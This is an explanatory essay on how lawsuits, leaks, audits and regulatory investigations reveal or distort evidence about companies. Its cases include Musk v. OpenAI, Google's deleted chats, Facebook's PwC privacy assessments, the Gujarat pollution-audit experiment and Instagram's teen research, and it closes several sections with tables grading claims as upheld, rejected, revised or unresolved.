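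Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. The judge had used the journal for those claims, but it remained central to the trial, which went ahead on claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes Musk's lawyer reading out the line about $1 billion after Brockman had valued his stake at almost $30 billion.

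Brockman testified that the "morally bankrupt" conduct he had in mind was voting Musk off the board, which he thought would have served OpenAI's mission but made it "hard to look at yourself in the mirror", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. This fits other lines from the same day, including one recording Sutskever's view that removing Musk would be immoral. It fits less well with the entry itself, where the wrong would be "to convert to a b-corp without him". Brockman also denied ever committing to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, as Yuan (2026) reported in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*. He called the notes painful and deeply personal but told the court he was not ashamed of anything in them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

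After two weeks of testimony, the judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors believed (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026). But the jurors never had to decide that. On May 18 they took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, who was not bound by their verdict, agreed (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The verdict implies that Musk knew enough to sue, or should have, more than three years before he did, but it does not settle whether the founders misled him in 2017.

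### Google's deleted chats

Brockman's lawyers could argue about his journal because it still existed. Google's internal chat program, by contrast, deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. Google automatically preserved the emails of employees under a litigation hold, but until early 2023 it left them to decide which chats to save.

Rule 37 reserves its harshest penalties for a party that meant to deprive its opponent of evidence. If the party was careless, the judge may only repair any harm to the other side. Three federal judges applied this rule to Google's chats in different ways.

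In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing Epic Games' suit over Google's app store, found that Google had intended to keep internal chats from its opponents. At the trial that December he told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic. Judge Amit Mehta decided the Justice Department's case about internet search without a jury, and ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He declined to punish Google for the missing chats because doing so would not have changed the result, but warned that it might be punished in a future case. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, deciding a case about advertising technology, said that Google's handling of evidence and its misuse of legal privilege might well deserve sanctions. She imposed none because the surviving evidence had already persuaded her that Google broke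 the law.

The judges disagreed less about Google's conduct than about whether a fair result required a penalty. None of them could establish what the deleted chats had said. The default setting deleted chats after a day regardless of their content, so it is weak evidence about any particular message. Surviving chats in which employees asked each other to turn the history off before discussing something sensitive were better evidence, because people have little reason to do that for routine messages.

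### OpenAI's accusation against xAI

In August 2025 xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that including ChatGPT in Apple's software illegally shut out competitors such as xAI's Grok. In a February filing, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically and intentionally destroying evidence. It said xAI had not produced any internal documents about the substance of its claims. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also asked the court to appoint a forensic examiner.

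Its main evidence was a sworn statement from xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and that Musk set the two men's messages to each other to disappear within a week. He also said that executives' messages disappeared sooner when the information was more sensitive. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI was already suing OpenAI in another case.

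OpenAI asked xAI to admit that its executives and employees had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. According to OpenAI, xAI first objected that the question was irrelevant, then denied the request on December 31, saying it was not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that nobody could be aware of messages that had already disappeared. The denial proves little, since xAI could truthfully have given the same answer whether its staff had sent thousands of these messages or none.

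The former finance chief now works for OpenAI, so he is hardly a neutral witness. He knew firsthand what he and Musk wrote to each other, but the claim that Musk wanted to keep evidence from opponents rests on his understanding of Musk's motives. Earlier court rulings make the accusation more plausible. In 2022 a Delaware judge found it likely that people around Musk had let Signal delete messages relevant to Twitter's suit against him. In September 2025 the court in *Musk v. Altman* concluded that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" with Musk's production of text messages. Neither ruling concerned xAI's conduct in the Texas case, which was still open against OpenAI when Musk moved to drop Apple from it, according to AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026).

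### Facebook emails in the British Parliament

Sometimes one side's exhibits become public even though the court has sealed them. Six4Three, the maker of an app that searched for photographs of users' friends in bikinis, sued Facebook in California in 2015 after Facebook cut off the app's access to friends' data. The judge sealed the internal emails that Six4Three obtained. In November 2018, when Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, was visiting London, House of Commons officials demanded the files and warned him of the penalties for refusing. Kramer handed them over, and a committee investigating disinformation published about 250 pages that December.

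Facebook's lawyers had searched for the emails, Six4Three's lawyers had chosen the ones that helped their case, and the committee had chosen from those. Facebook complained that Six4Three had cherry-picked them to tell one side of the story. The complaint accurately described how litigants choose exhibits, but it did not show that the committee's conclusions were wrong.

The committee's chairman, Damian Collins, said that Facebook had let favored companies keep access to friends' data after it restricted everyone else. Facebook had already told Congress that it gave 61 companies extra time, usually six months. The emails showed Mark Zuckerberg and his managers discussing whether to charge developers for data. Zuckerberg replied that Facebook had considered the idea and rejected it. In 2019 NBC News obtained thousands more pages from the case and reported that Facebook had decided against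 selling the data directly, but had given access as a reward to companies that bought advertising or shared their own data. Readers who concluded that Facebook sold its users' data were therefore wrong about the form of the deal, though Facebook did get something of value for access.

An email can clearly show what an executive decided, even without further context, but not prove the legal claim that lawyers base on it. In January 2013, a Facebook manager proposed cutting off the friend-finding feature for Vine, a new video app owned by Twitter, and Zuckerberg answered, "Yup, go for it." The Federal Trade Commission used the exchange in its antitrust suit against Facebook, now Meta, but lost the case in November 2025 because the judge found that the company no longer held a monopoly.

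### The tobacco archive

The tobacco litigation went much further by opening whole collections to the public. Its most famous documents were first leaked. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who reviewed files for lawyers representing the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages. In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of them from an anonymous sender. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had described its business as selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". A few weeks before the box arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

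In 1994, a reader could reasonably have doubted that one lawyer's memo reflected what the tobacco industry knew. In 1998, a settlement with Minnesota put millions of pages from several companies into public depositories, and a settlement with 46 other states required the companies to post their documents online. Researchers could then compare the memo with the work of other companies' scientists and check whether managers had acted on what they read. In 2006, after a trial with a large record and witnesses from both sides, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had known for decades that nicotine was addictive and had publicly denied it. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

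Every historian who uses an open archive still chooses search terms and quotations, but other researchers can repeat the search, count the documents that contradict the historian's conclusions, and publish what was left out. Six4Three's opponents could check its selection this way only inside a sealed case. Lawsuits over harm to teenagers have since made many more of Meta's documents public, though mostly as exhibits rather than in a searchable archive.

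### Coding ExxonMobil's documents

In 2015 reporters at InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times used old Exxon documents to report that the oil company's scientists had warned managers about global warming from the late 1970s, and that the company had later cast doubt on it in public. ExxonMobil accused the reporters of cherry-picking and challenged people to read all the documents and make up their own minds.

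In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, analyzed 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications, and 36 advertorials (paid newspaper articles that looked like editorials). The set included the papers that ExxonMobil had cited in its own defense. Supran and Oreskes read each document and coded its position on whether climate change was real and caused by humans, serious, and solvable. Because they coded every document in the set, their result did not depend on a few striking quotations.

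Among documents that took a position, and after allowing for reasonable scientific doubt, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, while 81 percent expressed doubt.

Supran and Oreskes included every document they could obtain, but reporters and the company had chosen which internal files to release, so the 80 percent figure for those files may not hold for the rest of ExxonMobil's archive. The main result does not depend on them, because the peer-reviewed papers, which no hostile reporter had selected, contrast just as sharply with the advertorials.

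ExxonMobil paid for a critique by Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on this kind of coding, who objected among other things that Supran and Oreskes had done the coding themselves. That objection is reasonable because the two had publicly criticized the oil industry, and independent coders who did not know the source of each text would have been better. The company also objected that they had combined Exxon and Mobil, which were separate until 1999, and so had compared Mobil's advertorials with Exxon's science. In 2020, Supran and Oreskes responded by adding documents and analyzing the companies separately, and concluded that each had misled the public.

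ExxonMobil won a related case in December 2019, when a New York judge ruled that the state had not proved that the company misled investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate regulation. Supran and Oreskes had not tested that claim, which concerned a different audience and statements from those they studied.

### Verdicts on claims from lawsuits

| Claim | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
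|---|---|---|
| Brockman wanted a for-profit OpenAI in late 2017 | The longer passages confirm the preference | Upheld |
| Brockman called OpenAI's nonprofit commitment a lie | He wrote that a promise would be a lie if they converted three months later | Rejected |
| Musk insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain a philanthropic endeavor | Call notes show that he was planning a for-profit structure with a philanthropic purpose | Revised |
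| OpenAI's founders deceived Musk about the nonprofit | The verdict concerned only whether he had sued in time | Unresolved |
| Google failed to preserve chats that it should have kept | Donato found that it had done so deliberately, and two other judges criticized its conduct | Upheld |
| Google's missing chats contained damaging evidence | Nobody recovered them | Unresolved |
| xAI deliberately destroyed relevant messages | A former executive's sworn statement supports it; xAI denied the request for admission | Unresolved |
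| Facebook let favored companies keep access to friends' data | Facebook had told Congress that 61 companies received extra time | Upheld |
| Facebook sold its users' data | It considered charging, then used access to reward advertisers and partners | Revised |
| Cigarette makers knew that nicotine was addictive while denying it | The wider archive and a federal court confirmed it | Upheld |
| The gap between ExxonMobil's science and its public message was a product of cherry-picking | The gap remained when researchers coded all 187 documents in their set | Rejected |

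## Audits and investigations ordered by regulators

Regulators can order a company to hire an auditor, or demand its documents and read them themselves, without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. Investigators, unlike auditors, can change their questions as they read, but the company can challenge their demands in court.

### How an audit works

Some criteria that a company has to meet are precise and easy to check, such as "delete a closed account's data within 30 days". A vague criterion like "protect users' privacy" is harder to check, so the company usually translates it into *controls*, which are specific procedures such as reviewing each new feature before launch, and the auditor checks that staff carry them out. The audit's *scope* is the products, subsidiaries and dates it covers.

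Auditors cannot check every use of a control, so they take samples. If staff skip 2 percent of their privacy reviews, an auditor who examines 25 at random has a 60 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If staff skip 10 percent, the chance falls to 7 percent. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread neglect, but auditors can easily miss occasional failures, and a single failure can expose millions of people.

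Auditors can inspect records, repeat a procedure themselves, or ask managers whether they followed it. Asking managers is the cheapest method but provides the weakest evidence. The amount of checking determines the *level of assurance*. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has checked enough to state that the controls worked, though there is a small risk of being wrong. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest the controls failed.

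The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for the same job next time.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how much audits are distorted when companies hire their own auditors, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, high-polluting plants there had hired auditors who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licenses. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

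The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a plant could not choose a lenient auditor. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

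Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Auditors had put 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Ordinary week-to-week changes in pollution would not produce such a cluster just under the limit, so the auditors were evidently inventing readings.

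The results for all pollutants show how reliable a clean reading was under each system. The last two rows assume that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was really within it. If they sometimes did, a clean reading was even less reliable.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
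| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | about 65% | about 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean reading | about 1.5 | about 7 |

A reader who was 50 percent confident that a plant was within the limit should have become about 61 percent confident after a clean reading under the old system, and about 88 percent confident under the new one. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

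Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which risked closure or losing their electricity, cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' research network, doesn't show that difference because it gives a single 28 percent reduction for air and water together. In 2015, Gujarat made random assignment of auditors the rule statewide.

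Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. Roughly 30 percent of the plants filed no audit in each year, and the dirtiest plants in the old system seem to have been among them. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people re-measuring pollution might eventually collude with the auditors.

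### How far the result applies to technology companies

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other industries, but they believe the conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. In every such market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

Re-measurement would work for some of a technology company's duties. A second team could time the replies to a new sample of user complaints, or test whether a privacy setting blocks what the company says it blocks. It could not re-measure whether a company had thought carefully enough about the risks its product poses to elections, because there is no legal limit to compare against and no instrument to measure it. Randomly assigning auditors would also be more expensive, since an auditor needs months to learn a large company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where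 these costs are high.

Large accounting firms have more to lose from a scandal than small environmental consultancies, so they are probably less likely to invent readings. But Duflo and colleagues note that concern for reputation has not reliably kept reporting quality high, even in American markets with only a few large auditors. A technology company may also not need a dishonest auditor if it can choose criteria it is sure to meet.

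### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order, which became final in 2012, required a privacy program and an outside assessment of it every two years for two decades. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

| Period | PwC's conclusion | What came out later |
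|---|---|---|
| August 2012 to February 2013 | Controls effective, with a caveat about device makers | The public learned of the caveat in 2018 |
| February 2013 to February 2015 | Controls effective | In 2014 an app collected the data that went to Cambridge Analytica |
| February 2015 to February 2017 | Controls effective | Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015 and accepted assurances that the data had been deleted |
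| February 2017 to February 2019 | Would have found the controls not effective | The FTC charged Facebook with similar failures |

Critics focused on the 2017 report because it was the most recent when the scandal broke. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy through a records request, pointed out that PwC had prepared the report after Cambridge Analytica got the data. But the app collected the data during the period that the 2015 report covered. The 2017 report can instead be criticized for passing Facebook's controls for a period when the company knew about the misuse and did not tell affected users.

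MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) explains how PwC could have approved the program. Facebook could choose the standard it was assessed against and change it between assessments. Under the accounting profession's rules, PwC needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and written policies often counted as evidence. A congressional staffer told MLex that assessors checked whether new employees attended privacy training, not whether they followed the rules afterward.

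Facebook gave phone makers access to users' data so that they could build Facebook features into their devices. In a caveat to its first report, PwC said it had found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether Microsoft and BlackBerry's maker complied with its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). Facebook later made similar deals with dozens of other companies, including Apple and Samsung, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*.

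Before the next assessment, Facebook changed the control from checking that phone makers complied with its data policy to requiring them to agree to it. PwC tested the new control and found no exceptions. That result was accurate, but it showed only that the companies had agreed to the policy.

ETCentric's *Facebook Fails to Police Device Makers' Use of Personal Data* reports that the FTC had the 2013 caveat from the start but redacted it from the copy it released in June 2018. The public learned of the caveat only because Facebook described it in a letter that October to Senator Ron Wyden, who shared the letter with the New York Times. The redaction removed the most useful sentence and left readers with the reassuring conclusion.

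The FTC was also unsure what PwC had covered, and in June 2015 and again in June 2017 it asked how the assessments had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought. Facebook (2015) described a program of 61 controls that applied to acquired companies where appropriate. PwC replied that it had left out businesses that continued to operate independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. Much of the explanation is blacked out in the public copies. WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014, was the largest acquisition of that period, so leaving out independently run businesses was a significant gap for anyone who took "Facebook" to mean the whole company.

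PwC had also approved Google's privacy program in a 2012 report. The FTC took Google to court that year for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, but it learned of the problem from the Wall Street Journal. No assessment prompted the FTC to act in either case.

PwC was more critical in 2019. It said it could not complete its work but would have concluded that the controls were not effective, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. It criticized how Facebook authorized app developers, vetted new products, trained staff and handled privacy incidents. PwC more likely looked harder once Congress and the FTC were investigating its client than found controls that had deteriorated since February 2017, because several of these weaknesses are basic and probably existed earlier.

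FTC chairman Joe Simons later wrote to a senator that the agency had "effectively removed" "insufficiently rigorous" assessors by not approving them again, according to Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019). The letter did not name PwC, but it was a reply about Facebook's case.

### What the 2019 order changed

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) imposed a $5 billion penalty, which Facebook accepted without admitting the allegations. As the Justice Department summarized them in court, the allegations included misleading settings that hid how to stop friends' apps from collecting a user's data. The order also corrected several weaknesses in PwC's assessments.

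- The assessor must examine each part of a privacy program that the order itself describes, so Facebook cannot avoid a requirement by rewriting a control.
- No finding may rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say. The assessor must list the documents, samples and interviews behind each conclusion and explain why they are sufficient.
- Facebook must tell the assessor all material facts, and the assessor must give the FTC its working documents on request, with no exception for confidentiality or legal privilege.
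- The program and the assessments explicitly cover WhatsApp.
- Facebook still selects the assessor, but an FTC official must approve the choice. Only a committee of independent directors can agree to remove the assessor, whom they must meet every quarter without management in the room.

These rules do less than the Gujarat reforms to separate the auditor from the company. Facebook still selects the assessor, and no second team repeats a random sample of the tests. The FTC's veto and its access to the working documents make a lenient report riskier for the assessor, but only if the FTC reads those documents.

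The first report under the new rules was much less flattering than PwC's first three. Swift (2021), in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses,'* reported that the consulting firm Protiviti examined the six months to April 2021 and found "gaps and weaknesses". Protiviti also credited Facebook with substantial investment and called the order a watershed for the company. A report with both praise and specific faults is more informative than an unqualified pass, because an assessor who wanted only to please the client would have left out the faults.

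The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* (2023) cited the assessor's findings, alleged that Meta had not fully complied, and proposed stricter terms. Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it had worked intensively on the findings since the assessment and expected the next one to show substantial progress. It added that the coding errors, the FTC's other main evidence, dated from years earlier, and that it had found, fixed and disclosed them itself. Meta also sued to stop the FTC from reopening the order. A judge dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived it, and in April 2026 the government was still opposing Meta's request to halt the proceedings, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). No court has decided whether the gaps amounted to a violation.

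### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms and search engines to hire auditors every year, and it restricts the most obvious conflicts of interest that this creates. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. An auditor cannot have sold the company other services on the same subjects in the previous year, and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row.

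The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each duty and then an overall opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The first reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Several large platforms received negative opinions, but a negative opinion could result from a single defective form or from a serious breach, so the conclusions on individual duties are much more useful. PwC's public reports on Facebook contained no comparable conclusions.

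The quality of those conclusions depends on how precise each duty is. An auditor can check whether a platform gives users a reason when it removes their posts. The act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, such as threats to elections, but does not say how to measure effectiveness. If an auditor adopts the platform's own benchmark, a positive conclusion means the platform met a standard it set for itself, as Facebook did with phone makers. Platforms can fairly reply that somebody had to define the terms, and that the Commission had issued little guidance when the first audits began.

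Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The act allows this if the auditor explains why, and an auditor has good reason not to prejudge the findings of a regulator with stronger powers. But readers then learn least about the duties where there is most reason for doubt, and a missing conclusion is not evidence that the company complied or that it didn't.

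The best test of these audits would be a case in which the Commission proved a breach of a duty after an auditor had found that the company met it in the same period. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, a defective archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, was not a clean test. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out, so it identified the problems without them.

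### The District of Columbia's subpoena to Meta

In June 2021 the attorney general of the District of Columbia subpoenaed Meta for documents about vaccine misinformation on Facebook. Meta had been announcing how much false Covid-19 content it had removed, and the attorney general wanted to know whether its enforcement matched its promises. Meta handed over some material but refused to identify the accounts that might have broken its rules or say what it had done about them.

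In November 2021, the D.C. attorney general asked a court to enforce the subpoena against Meta. The District's highest court ruled in his favor in September 2023, 27 months after the subpoena and four months after the US government had ended the Covid-19 public health emergency. The two sides settled in the spring of 2024, and Meta agreed to the publication of internal studies. The attorney general's report later that year based its findings on about twenty of these studies, not on the account records sought in the lawsuit. The ruling established the office's power to demand such records, but the public did not see them.

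The page numbers give an unusual measure of how selective the appendix is. Lawyers stamp consecutive numbers on the pages they hand over, and the stamps in the appendix run from 1 to 1,275. The appendix contains 386 of those pages, or about 30 percent. The rest may include duplicates, legal objections or answers to other questions, so the figure does not prove that the selection is unfair. Six of the 21 exhibits from Meta's files are labeled as excerpts. Meta warned in an attached notice that the studies might not represent all its research on a topic and might lack necessary context.

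The studies strongly support one of the report's findings. In February 2021 Meta's researchers learned that users counted misleading posts as misinformation, including true statements presented without key context. Meta's removal policy was mainly about false claims, and the company had a separate internal system for ranking posts that could discourage vaccination without breaking its rules. The attorney general argues that Meta should have explained this difference to users. But the report also quotes a public Meta page, captured in December 2021, which said the company would limit the spread of some misleading or sensationalized posts that did not violate its policies, so Meta did give a partial explanation.

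In other places the report goes further than the studies. Its summary says that vaccine *misinformation* remained "rampant" in parts of the platform. Meta's researchers had used the word for *vaccine-hesitant* comments, a wider category that includes religious objections and worries about how new the vaccines were. The report acknowledges that not all such comments are misleading, but its summary does not explain that the researchers were describing this wider category.

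The report also says that exposure to misinformation "resulted in" people rejecting vaccines. Much of its evidence is correlational. In one Meta survey, users who had interacted with misinformation were more than twice as likely to be uninterested in vaccination, but people who already opposed vaccines probably sought out such posts. An academic study that Meta's researchers cited is better evidence because it compared people who saw a piece of misinformation with people who saw factual information. The first group's intention to get vaccinated was 6.2 percent lower.

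In a dispute over twelve prominent anti-vaccine activists, the two sides chose figures that measure different things. In March 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, said that up to 73 percent of the anti-vaccine content it had analyzed on Facebook originated with the twelve. In August Meta replied that they accounted for about 0.05 percent of views of all vaccine-related content, including posts in favor of vaccines. The attorney general's report cites Meta's reply as a source on the accounts Meta removed, but omits this objection.

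The subpoenaed studies partly support the campaign group's argument that a small minority of accounts dominated. In one segment of US users, 111 accounts, or 0.016 percent of the people posting vaccine-hesitant content, produced half of the hesitant content those users saw. But reaching half took about a hundred accounts, and the figure covers hesitant posts as well as false ones. Meta had this analysis when it disputed the campaign group's numbers, and the public could not read it until the settlement.

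### How the claims fared

| Claim | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 93 percent of audited Gujarat plants met the particulate limit | Independent re-measurement found 59 percent above it | Rejected |
| Facebook's privacy controls protected users' data from 2013 to 2017 | An app collected data on millions of people for Cambridge Analytica, and the FTC chairman criticized the assessors' rigor | Rejected |
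| Facebook had fixed its oversight of phone makers by the 2015 assessment | It had replaced checks on compliance with a signed agreement | Rejected |
| Meta violated the 2019 privacy order | The assessor found gaps; Meta disputes a violation, and litigation continues | Unresolved |
| Meta knew that users defined misinformation more broadly than its policy did | Its own February 2021 study recorded the difference | Upheld |
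| Vaccine misinformation was "rampant" on Facebook, by its researchers' account | They used the word for vaccine-hesitant comments, only some of which were misleading | Revised |
| Twelve people were behind most anti-vaccine content on Facebook | Meta's study found extreme concentration, but among about a hundred accounts in one segment of users | Revised |
| Meta illegally deceived consumers about vaccine misinformation | The two sides settled before any court decided | Unresolved |

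## Instagram's research on teenagers, seen through every route

Between 2019 and 2021, Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) studied how Instagram affected its teenage users. Haugen leaked some of that research, and the company then published an annotated selection of it. Lawyers for states, school districts and families later obtained more, and juries have decided some of their cases. Haugen, the company and the lawyers each chose different documents to show what the company knew about harm to teenagers.

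### The leaked slides

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), published on September 14, described five presentations from Haugen's files. Other outlets most often repeated the headline of a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explains how the researchers got that number. They asked Instagram users in six countries six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions each about bad experiences in the past 30 days. Anyone who answered yes at least once then got follow-up questions about a single experience, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the follow-up on body image. About a third of them chose "worse", 22 percent chose "better" and 45.5 percent saw no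 impact, according to *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) by Raychoudhury, then Facebook's head of research.

The famous slide therefore represents fewer than 50 girls. Even in a random sample of 150, chance alone could move the result by seven or eight percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random.

The percentage covers only girls who had recently felt bad about their bodies, so the share of all girls is smaller. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 girls on Instagram had felt that way. About 130 of them would say Instagram made it worse, which is 13 percent of all the girls. If 600 had, the share would be about 20 percent. It would reach one in three only if every girl had felt that way.

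Facebook's description of these girls as "already experiencing" problems is also inaccurate. The researchers asked about the past 30 days, so a girl whose unhappiness began while she was using Instagram would also have answered yes.

The other famous number is in Haugen's complaint to the SEC, which stated that Instagram worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury for 13.5 percent of teenage girls, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2021). That figure probably came from the same survey. Raychoudhury reported that among girls who had struggled with such thoughts, 38 percent felt that Instagram helped and 49 percent saw no impact, which leaves about 13 percent. Fewer than 200 people of all ages answered the follow-up, so the 13.5 percent represents fewer than 30 girls.

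New Hampshire Public Radio (2021) reported the figure as the share of British teenage girls who said Instagram worsened suicidal thoughts. Michigan Public reported it the same day without naming a country. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* still gives the British version. All three omitted that the figure covered only girls who had reported such thoughts.

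The British label seems to come from a different presentation, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive". Its researchers surveyed 1,221 American and 1,282 British teenagers (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022, *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*). They asked which feelings the teenagers had had in the past month, including wanting to kill themselves, and whether any had started on Instagram. The Journal reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British and 6 percent of the Americans traced those thoughts to Instagram.

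Facebook noted beside the slide that only 16 people in the whole survey had said so. The slide's percentages left out everyone who had a problem but did not think it had started on Instagram, and that omission alone roughly doubled the percentages.

Sixteen people out of 2,503 is about 0.6 percent. About 22 million American teenagers opened Instagram each day. If 0.6 percent held for all of them, which this survey cannot show, the total would be well over 100,000.

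| Figure as reported | Whom the percentage covers | People behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram worsens body image for one in three teenage girls | Girls who had felt bad about their bodies in the past 30 days, in six countries | Fewer than 50, out of fewer than 150 |
| Instagram worsens suicidal thoughts for 13.5 percent of girls, or of British girls | Girls who had reported suicidal thoughts or self-harm, apparently in the same six countries | Fewer than 30 |
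| 13 percent of British and 6 percent of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts trace them to Instagram | Teenagers with such thoughts, minus many who did not blame Instagram | 16, out of 2,503 surveyed |

### Facebook's annotations

Facebook published two of the presentations on September 29, 2021, with a comment beside each slide. The company had an interest in making the numbers look smaller, but Haugen had copies of the originals, so it could not easily have invented the conditions it said applied to them. The Journal had also reported the condition on the one-in-three figure.

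The corrections about method are sound. The researchers did not use a representative sample, and they asked teenagers to judge for themselves whether Instagram caused a problem. Candice Odgers, a psychologist quoted in NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021), found that most teenagers say phones and social media harm them, but that objective measures of their use show little connection with distress. The article disclosed that its author's husband worked for Facebook, but readers can check the published studies and sample sizes it relies on.

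Another leaked slide claimed that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression without prompting. It drew on discussions with 40 teenagers whom Facebook had recruited because they were struggling. According to the annotations, the moderators' guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. Some of the teenagers may have blamed Instagram before anyone asked, but "unprompted" was too strong a description.

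Facebook repeatedly pointed out that the research could not show cause and effect. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* treated this as an attempt to play down the findings. It probably was, but the caveat was also correct.

Facebook's defense ignored its own reminder about the limits of the research. Raychoudhury wrote that for 11 of 12 problems, girls who had the problem were more likely to think Instagram helped than hurt. That claim relies on the same small, unrepresentative groups answering the same vague question, so it cannot show that Instagram helps girls if those answers are too weak to show harm.

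She also pointed out that most girls with body-image problems said Instagram had eased those problems or had no impact on them. A critic could combine the answers in the same way and say that 78 percent reported either harm or no impact.

Two of her complaints about the Journal were weak. She wrote that the paper had not made clear that the one-in-three figure covered only girls with the problem, but the reporters had described the slide as "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues", and her own post quotes those words. They had also reported that most teenagers could manage the effects, and that two company researchers had warned them about small samples and unclear causes. Readers who saw only the headline, which used the word "toxic", missed these qualifications.

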